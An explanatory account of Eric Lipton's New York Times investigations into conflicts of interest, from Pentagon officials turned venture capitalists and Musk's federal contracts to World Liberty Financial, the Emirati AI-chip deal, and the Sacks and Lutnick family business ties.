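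In "New Spin on a Revolving Door: Pentagon Officials Turned Venture Capitalists", published on December 30, 2023, Lipton identified at least 50 former Pentagon and national security officials working for funds that invested in defense companies. Most had left government within the previous five years. Retiring generals had long taken jobs at Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but venture capital offers a different reward, because funds buy shares in young companies and profit when a few of them become valuable. If a fund owns a tenth of a start-up worth $100 million, and a large military order raises the company's value to $1 billion, the fund gains $90 million. Its partners usually keep about a fifth of the profits, or $18 million here, far more than most lobbyists could earn from one client.

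Many of the former officials kept in touch with the Pentagon or Congress and pressed for changes that could help companies their funds had invested in. They had some success, according to a summary of the story in ArnoldIT's *Remember Ike and the MIC* (2024). The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, began reporting directly to the defense secretary. The government also dropped a rule that had barred companies mostly backed by venture capital from certain small-business grants.

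Little of this activity shows up in lobbying records. Former officials at these funds usually call themselves advisers and often do not register as lobbyists, as Texas Standard noted in a radio segment on the story. Federal cooling-off periods typically bar former officials only from representing someone before their old agency, and only for a year or two, as the economist Eliet-Doillet explains in a paper that cites Lipton's findings. Former officials can usually still give advice behind the scenes or approach other parts of the government.

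Lipton published a companion list of names and investments, which let readers check the count. Two firms on the list publicized it on their own websites. Former officials with Pentagon contacts are a selling point for a firm trying to attract investors. The Chertoff Group's *Eric Lipton of the NY Times writes about The Pentagon Road* reproduced the firm's entry, which included Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, and Lipton's remark that two of Chertoff's colleagues were among the few people listed who had registered as lobbyists. Shield Capital's *The Pentagon Road to Venture Capital* (2023) linked to the whole list.

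Investors mainly defended themselves by saying that they promoted types of technology rather than single companies, and that the country needed the technology quickly. The Cipher Brief's *Navigating the Frontier of Venture Capital and National Security* argued more generally that private money helps the government adopt new tools before its adversaries do. The claim about promoting types of technology is weaker than it sounds, because a fund that owns three drone companies profits when the Pentagon buys more drones, whichever company wins the contract. The claim about urgency may well be true, and Lipton's own reporting on the Navy supports it.

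Investors can also say that they, rather than taxpayers, pay for the failures. David Ulevitch of Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest funds in the field, told Semafor that he expected many of its investments to lose money (*A military-industrial-financial complex is rising in America*). But that arrangement is changing. Mathews (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is committing $150M to a maritime-tech VC fund* that the Pentagon has begun to put money into venture funds itself, including $150 million for one that specializes in maritime technology.

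Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who reviewed Lipton's list before publication, accused the investors of putting private gain ahead of national security. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* cast doubt on the weapons themselves, arguing that earlier "miracle weapons", from the electronic sensors of the Vietnam War onward, had not transformed war as promised. Lipton's story established who had moved and what they stood to gain. To show that the military had bought the wrong thing as a result, he would have needed to compare particular purchases with alternatives, some of which did not yet exist.

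### SpaceX in Texas

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket business, was the most successful venture-backed defense company. Ukraine's army depended on SpaceX's Starlink satellites for internet access, and Musk had declined to provide service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian forces there. Lipton told Fresh Air that the episode had alarmed the Pentagon, which had traditionally owned its weapons and satellites. Kendall had just said that the Air Force was re-examining its contracts so that a private owner could not refuse service during a war.

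In July 2024 Lipton reported on SpaceX's launch site at Boca Chica, on the Texas coast, which is surrounded by a state park and a national wildlife refuge. A local conservation group had checked nine shorebird nests before a June 6 launch of Starship, the company's largest rocket. Afterward, all nine had damaged or missing eggs. The timing made the launch the most likely cause, though nine nests are a small sample and predators also take eggs. Lipton also counted at least 19 fires, leaks, explosions and other problems since 2019. An April 2023 launch had broken up the concrete pad, thrown debris across public land and started a fire in the park.

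Lipton was as interested in the regulators as in the birds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, was also supposed to encourage the space industry. The wildlife agency could object to a launch but could not stop it, and NASA and the Pentagon wanted Starship to succeed. An FAA official conceded to Lipton that the agency had not intended debris to land in parks, but pointed out that nobody had been hurt. Musk replied on X, his social media site, that he would atone for "this heinous crime" by giving up omelets for a week. In 2025 the FAA raised the site's limit from five Starship launches a year to 25.

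### Musk's contracts and regulators

During the 2024 campaign, Trump promised to put Musk in charge of a commission on government efficiency. On October 20, Lipton and three colleagues reported what the job would mean for Musk, given how much business he had before the government. In the previous year, 17 federal agencies had promised his companies $3 billion under nearly 100 contracts. Over a decade the total was at least $15.4 billion, and probably more, because public records leave out classified work. His companies also faced at least 20 recent investigations or reviews, including some into the safety of Tesla's cars. In September, SpaceX had complained that licensing a rocket took longer than building one.

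After the election, NPR asked Trump's team what conflict-of-interest rules would apply to Musk, but had received no answer when it broadcast *Elon Musk spent a sliver of his fortune helping to elect Trump* (2024). Warren explained in NPR's *Sen. Warren urges Trump to hold Musk accountable for conflicts of interest* (2024) that she had pressed the transition team on the same question. That December, Lipton, Kirsten Grind and Sheera Frenkel reported that the military had opened three reviews into whether Musk and SpaceX had followed the reporting rules for people with security clearances, including those on contacts with foreign leaders. The story relied partly on unnamed sources. Musk did not address the details, but wrote on X that "deep state traitors" were after him.

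Once Trump took office, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut staff and spending across the government. As a temporary federal employee, Musk was subject to the conflict-of-interest law that exempts the president. On February 11, 2025, Lipton and Grind reported that firings and cuts under Trump had affected at least 11 agencies with more than 32 open investigations, complaints or enforcement actions involving Musk's companies. For example, Trump had fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board, leaving it with too few members to decide cases, some of which concerned Musk's businesses.

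The White House said Musk would excuse himself if a conflict arose, which left him to judge when one had. Musk told reporters his work was too public for anyone to miss wrongdoing. Lipton, more careful than many of Musk's critics, told Democracy Now!, "At a minimum, it's an appearance of conflict of interest," and added that the disruption across the government had "benefited his operations". The count supports this but does not show that Musk chose the targets for that reason. The cuts also hit many agencies that had no cases against him, and Trump himself decided on some of the firings.

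In March Lipton reported that SpaceX was in line for billions of dollars in new federal business. Some of it would probably have come under any president, because no competitor could launch as often or as cheaply. That advantage was a weaker explanation for a policy change at the Commerce Department, which ran a $42 billion program to bring fast internet to rural areas. The program had strongly favored fiber-optic cable under President Biden, but the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered a review that opened it more fully to satellite services such as SpaceX's Starlink.

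Musk left the government at the end of May. A report by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on his 130 days there listed federal contracts and official promotion of his businesses, including a display of Teslas at the White House and a television appearance in which Lutnick told viewers to buy Tesla stock. In early 2026 Musk merged SpaceX with xAI, his artificial intelligence company, and planned to put data centers in orbit, according to KQED's *It's Elon Musk's World. We're Just Living In It*.

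## AI chips, data centers and officials' family businesses, 2025–2026

Musk had brought his own companies' interests into government, but in the stories Lipton wrote next, the official's sons usually ran the business. Three of these stories were among the seven that won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting, all of which the Pulitzer Prizes reprinted. *The 2026 Pulitzer Prize Announcement* (2026) lists the staff of the *Times* as the winner, ahead of finalists from the *San Francisco Chronicle* and ProPublica. The *Times* won for exposing how Trump had "shattered constraints on conflicts of interest", according to the citation. Lipton's colleagues wrote the other four stories, on Trump's donors, his demand for about $230 million from the Justice Department, a golf development in Vietnam, and the government's retreat from lawsuits against cryptocurrency companies.

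### World Liberty Financial

Lipton, David Yaffe-Bellany and Ben Protess published the first of the three on April 29, 2025, about World Liberty Financial, a company that sells cryptocurrency. Trump and his sons had launched it in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, a real estate developer and old friend of Trump's, and Witkoff's son Zach. A Trump family business owned 60 percent of the company and was entitled to 75 percent of certain revenue from coin sales. Those sales totaled only $2.7 million by the end of October 2024 but passed $550 million after Trump won the election. Many of the buyers were abroad and could legally buy the coins, although foreigners may not donate to American presidential campaigns.

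The reporters also found that World Liberty had privately asked smaller crypto companies to buy $10 million to $30 million each of its coins. World Liberty would then buy a smaller amount of the other company's coins and keep the difference, as much as 20 percent of what that company had paid. Other investors would see that the president's company had bought a start-up's coins, without knowing that the start-up had paid for the endorsement. Several companies refused. World Liberty's spokesman denied that these were one-sided payments for a service and called them mutual investments, which he said were common in the industry.

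A spokeswoman for Trump said he had no conflict of interest because his children managed his assets in a trust. He still benefited financially, as he had in his first term.

### Two deals with the Emirates

Lipton, Yaffe-Bellany, Bradley Hope, Tripp Mickle and Paul Mozur published "Anatomy of Two Giant Deals" on September 15, 2025, after interviewing more than 75 people, many of whom spoke anonymously. The central figure was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and brother of its president. He oversaw $1.5 trillion of the country's wealth and personally controlled G42, a technology company that needed AI chips, whose export the United States restricted.

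Under President Biden, American officials had worried that the chips would end up helping China. The Emirates had held joint exercises with the Chinese military, and G42 had partnerships with Chinese technology companies. China might not need to acquire the chips to develop AI for weapons, since access to an Emirati data center could be enough. Alan Estevez, then a senior Commerce Department official, recalled telling Tahnoon that he would have to choose between the United States and China. The Biden administration allowed G42 a small number of chips through a deal with Microsoft, with rules on their use, and G42 agreed to get rid of some of its Chinese technology.

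After Trump returned to office, the family's business with the Emiratis and the government's negotiations over chips moved forward in the same months.

| 2025 | World Liberty | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| January | Fiacc Larkin, G42's head of crypto, becomes World Liberty's chief strategic adviser | |
| March | Zach Witkoff announces a new coin, USD1 | Tahnoon visits Washington and dines with Trump, Steve Witkoff and much of the cabinet |
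| April | | Trump fires six National Security Council officials, including David Feith, who wanted tighter limits on chip exports |
| Early May | Zach Witkoff announces that a firm chaired by Tahnoon will use USD1 for a $2 billion investment | A new proposal raises the Emirates' supply from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000 |
| Mid-May | | Trump announces the chip agreement in Abu Dhabi |
| September | | The two governments have yet to complete the agreement |
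| November | | The *Times* reports that the United States has approved it |

The $2 billion went to Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. MGX, an investment firm that Tahnoon chaired, was buying a stake in Binance and agreed to pay in USD1, a stablecoin, or digital coin with a fixed price of one dollar. World Liberty receives a dollar for each coin it sells, invests that dollar, and keeps the return for as long as the coin stays in circulation. At 4 percent interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year. The Emiratis were making a large payment anyway, but their choice of USD1 was worth tens of millions of dollars a year to World Liberty, the Trump and Witkoff families' company.

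MGX said it had compared several stablecoins on business suitability, the assets behind them and their record of following regulations. World Liberty had announced USD1 only weeks earlier, so it had very little record to examine. Binance also wanted something from Washington, because its founder, Changpeng Zhao, was seeking a pardon after serving four months in prison for money-laundering violations. Trump granted the pardon that October.

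Under the chip agreement, G42 would get a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year, as many as the whole country would have received under the earlier figure. In return, the administration said, the Emirates would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on American industry over a decade. Several American officials hoped Tahnoon would first promise to cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that further demands could wreck the deal and that the two sides could settle security guarantees later. G42 said it was committed to safeguards and audits to keep American technology out of the wrong hands.

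Steve Witkoff was by then Trump's envoy to the Middle East. A federal ethics rule forbids officials to participate in matters that could benefit them or their relatives. Two unnamed people told the reporters that Witkoff had pressed senior White House officials to finish the chip agreement before Trump's trip to the region. In text messages that the reporters read, a G42 executive praised Witkoff and described an effort to get his help with the Commerce Department. The White House disputed that the executive had asked him for this help. It said that Witkoff was "briefed" on the talks but "did not participate".

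The evidence about Witkoff's finances is firmer. World Liberty said in May that he was giving up his whole stake, but his disclosure form showed he still had an interest in the company in August. The White House replied that he was still selling it and was working with ethics officials.

According to the story, there was no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. World Liberty and the White House both denied any connection. The closest thing to a direct link is that Larkin worked simultaneously for the company seeking chips and the company selling coins. His two jobs gave the two sides an easy way to talk, but nothing in the story shows that he discussed chips with anyone at World Liberty.

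The chip agreement also had other plausible causes, and a similar deal might well have gone through if World Liberty had never existed. Sacks and many technology executives believed the United States would lead in AI if data centers everywhere ran on American-designed chips. Sacks asked on a podcast whether Gulf money should be "the piggy bank for American A.I. or for Chinese A.I." Trump had removed Feith, a leading opponent, after a meeting with the activist Laura Loomer, who said her objections to Feith were unrelated to chips.

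Even without an explicit offer, Tahnoon could see that business with the president's family might help him, and Trump knew who had helped the family. Ethics rules keep officials out of such situations partly because an unstated bargain is almost impossible to prove.

### The waiver for David Sacks

Sacks kept working at his firm, Craft Ventures, while he advised the president. On March 31, 2025, the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave him an ethics waiver for decisions that might affect his holdings. Unlike Michael Catanzaro's waiver in the first term, which concerned his past work as a lobbyist, this one covered an official's current investments. Warrington justified it by saying that Sacks's personal AI investments were less than 2 percent of his holdings and that AI shares made up less than 1 percent of Craft's. Sacks and the firm were selling almost all of these investments and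 were due to finish by the end of June. Warrington also cited the "unique and invaluable perspective" Sacks brought to the job.

Sacks is a billionaire, and 2 percent of even a $1 billion fortune is $20 million. The percentages also don't reflect his ties to Craft's early investors, who included the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which Tahnoon now oversees, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. A venture capitalist who expects to raise money again has a reason to stay on good terms with such investors, even after selling shares. Craft said the Emirati investment was a "tiny percentage" of its funds. The White House said Sacks had no financial interest in the chip deal, had known no Emirati representatives before joining the government, and entered the negotiations only in May. But the reporters wrote that he argued for nearly unlimited chip sales to the region in meetings that began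 in late April.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's paperwork "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She said the waivers lacked objective analysis and in effect promised not to prosecute him. Sacks answered on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in investments at substantial personal cost, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. The sales count in his favor. The approval supports his claim that he acted legally, but it cannot show how he weighed the advice he gave.

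On November 30, 2025, Ryan Mac and four other *Times* reporters published a wider investigation that found Sacks had helped make policies that benefited him and his friends in the technology industry, according to KQED. Sacks called it an "anti-truth" hit job, SpaceDaily reported, and said he had hired a defamation law firm while the reporters were still working on it.

Sacks gave up the AI and crypto post in March 2026 but remained co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. That October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, AI czar. Clayton was also to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" coordinating the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

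### Howard Lutnick and the data centers

Lipton wrote the third of the prize-winning stories with Michael Rothfeld, Yaffe-Bellany and Ana Swanson, and published it on November 20, 2025. It also covers the Emirati agreement, and is about Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department issues the export licenses for AI chips. Lutnick told the Senate that the Emiratis would have to invest in American data centers on an equal scale in exchange for chips. He also pressed Saudi Arabia and South Korea to invest in the United States, and his department offered data center developers tax breaks, grants and help with power supplies.

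Before joining the government, Lutnick ran Cantor Fitzgerald, a Wall Street firm, and chaired Newmark, a real estate company in the same group. Newmark helps data center developers find land, power and loans, and takes a small percentage of each transaction. In the year before the story, it completed more than $25 billion in data center deals. Lutnick's sons Brandon, 27, and Kyle, 29, had taken over leading roles in the group, and they and their two younger siblings held a controlling stake.

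Lutnick announced in May 2025 that he was transferring his ownership to his children, under terms that excluded him from later profits and losses. The transfer took until early October. Until then, he had an ethics waiver that let him work on policies that might benefit the companies, but not on specific deals involving them. He said he was not allowed to talk to his sons about their work.

Fermi America, a start-up with no revenue, shows how the public and private roles overlapped. Rick Perry, energy secretary in Trump's first term, and Toby Neugebauer, a Republican donor, founded it in January 2025. They planned a huge data center in Amarillo, Texas, partly powered by nuclear energy and named after Trump. Kyle Lutnick toured the site in July, while his family's companies were helping Fermi raise money. Soon afterward his father announced that South Korea would invest $350 billion in the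 United States as part of a trade deal, and Neugebauer wanted some of that money for his nuclear plant.

In August, Howard Lutnick appeared at a business summit where Fermi and a South Korean manufacturer, Doosan Enerbility, announced plans to work together. He posed for a photograph with Neugebauer and a Doosan executive as they held their agreement. Days later, Fermi announced that it had raised $107.6 million. Newmark and Cantor earned $6 million, about 5.6 percent of the total, for their work on the fundraising. In October, Cantor helped manage Fermi's initial public offering, which valued the company at more than $12.5 billion and brought Cantor millions more in fees.

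Neugebauer said he had hired Newmark for its expertise and that asking for favors would only have hurt him. He still expected to get the Korean money. The Commerce Department said it had not decided where the money would go and so far planned to spend part of it on shipbuilding. The sons had earned their fees, but their client had not received the public money their father influenced. Their father's appearance at the summit may have made Fermi look safer to private investors, though the story has no evidence that any of them invested because of it.

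Lutnick's official work overlapped with Newmark's business on other projects too. In July he joined Trump in Pittsburgh to celebrate planned data centers, including one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. A few weeks later Newmark announced it had arranged a $4 billion joint venture for the Lancaster project. Newmark had also brokered more than $9.4 billion in loans for a partnership building a data center in Abilene, Texas. The Abilene site is part of Stargate, a network that the Emirates had agreed to help finance, although executives said the Emirati money might go to other sites. The Commerce Department said Lutnick had no role in the Pennsylvania deals and had only asked Middle Eastern governments to spend on American data centers in general.

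The reporters found no evidence that Lutnick had intervened in policy discussions to send business to his family. A long list of overlaps between his work and the family's business would not be such evidence. Newmark had expanded its data center team in 2023, before Lutnick took office, and called itself the industry's leader in this work, so any commerce secretary who promoted data centers would often deal with its clients. But for the same reason, Lutnick could hardly do his job without helping his children's company, even if he never mentioned it. Three ethics lawyers told the reporters it was unclear whether he had broken any rule, but said the family's connections raised questions about whether he was keeping enough distance. The White House said only the public interest guided him.

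In Fresh Air's *How Trump made an estimated $2.2 billion during the first year* (2026), Lipton said that Lutnick had complied with federal law by giving up his holdings and "does not actually legally have a conflict of interest". The criminal conflict-of-interest statute counts the financial interests of an official's spouse and minor children, but not those of adult children. Lipton still saw the appearance of a conflict, on a scale the country had perhaps never seen in a commerce secretary. Lutnick was still in the job when the interview aired in August 2026.

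### Tungsten, nuclear power and a subpoena

In 2026, Lipton also investigated the same families' dealings in other industries. He and Paul Sonne examined a plan to mine tungsten, a hard metal used in missiles, in Kazakhstan. In late 2025, Trump and Lutnick negotiated with Kazakhstan's president on behalf of a small American company, now called Kaz Resources. Around the same time, before the deal was public, Trump's sons Donald Jr. and Eric made their first related investment. One of the business partners had also turned to the Lutnick sons to raise hundreds of millions of dollars.

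The company began working with the federal government under Biden, so family ties are not the only possible explanation for that work. When the Fresh Air host asked whether the sons' investment was insider trading, Lipton said his evidence did not establish that. The families said they were private businesspeople supporting important industries. Cantor said it had worked in mining for years, which Lipton acknowledged.

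Lipton returned to AI in his reporting on nuclear power, because data centers were a large part of the growing demand for electricity. The administration was putting tens of billions of dollars into nuclear energy. Trump Media, the president's social media company, planned to merge with a nuclear company, and the Lutnick firms were raising money for nuclear start-ups.

Trump reported more than $2 billion in business income for 2025, over three times the previous year's figure, according to PBS News Hour's *Trump's $2B financial disclosure raises new ethics questions* (2026). Lipton told Fresh Air that $1.4 billion of it came from cryptocurrency. He was also tracking Trump's stock trades, about 3,700 since the start of 2025, according to WHYY's *Documenting corruption in the Trump White House*.

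He starts each of these investigations with a day-by-day chronology of what the government and the companies did, linking every entry to an original document. For the tungsten story, the chronology led him to a meeting between Lutnick and Kazakhstan's president in October 2025. He and Sonne identified the hotel from photographs, and Lipton found audio in a clip that the Kazakh president had posted. The method helps catch errors and show who acted first, but two events listed next to each other can look connected even if one would have happened without the other. Lipton says he includes the officials' replies in every story, which partly guards against this.

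Lipton said in August 2026 that he knew of no investigation of Trump's businesses by any Republican-led congressional committee. Democrats had written to agencies about many of Lipton's stories but had generally received no answer.

The Justice Department took an interest in Lipton's sources after he and four colleagues reported on security weaknesses in a plane that Qatar gave Trump for use as Air Force One. In July 2026, FBI agents waiting near Lipton's house served him with a subpoena to testify about that reporting. Tucker and Noveck (2026) reported in *Trump admin attempted to uncover phone records of NYT journalists and sources* that the administration also sought phone records of several *Times* journalists and some of their relatives. The records could have exposed people who had spoken to Lipton for unrelated stories, including the anonymous officials who had told him about the Emirati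 deals. The *Times* asked a court to block the subpoenas, and the government withdrew them. Lipton and his colleagues spent two more weeks reporting on the plane and published a longer story about its flaws.
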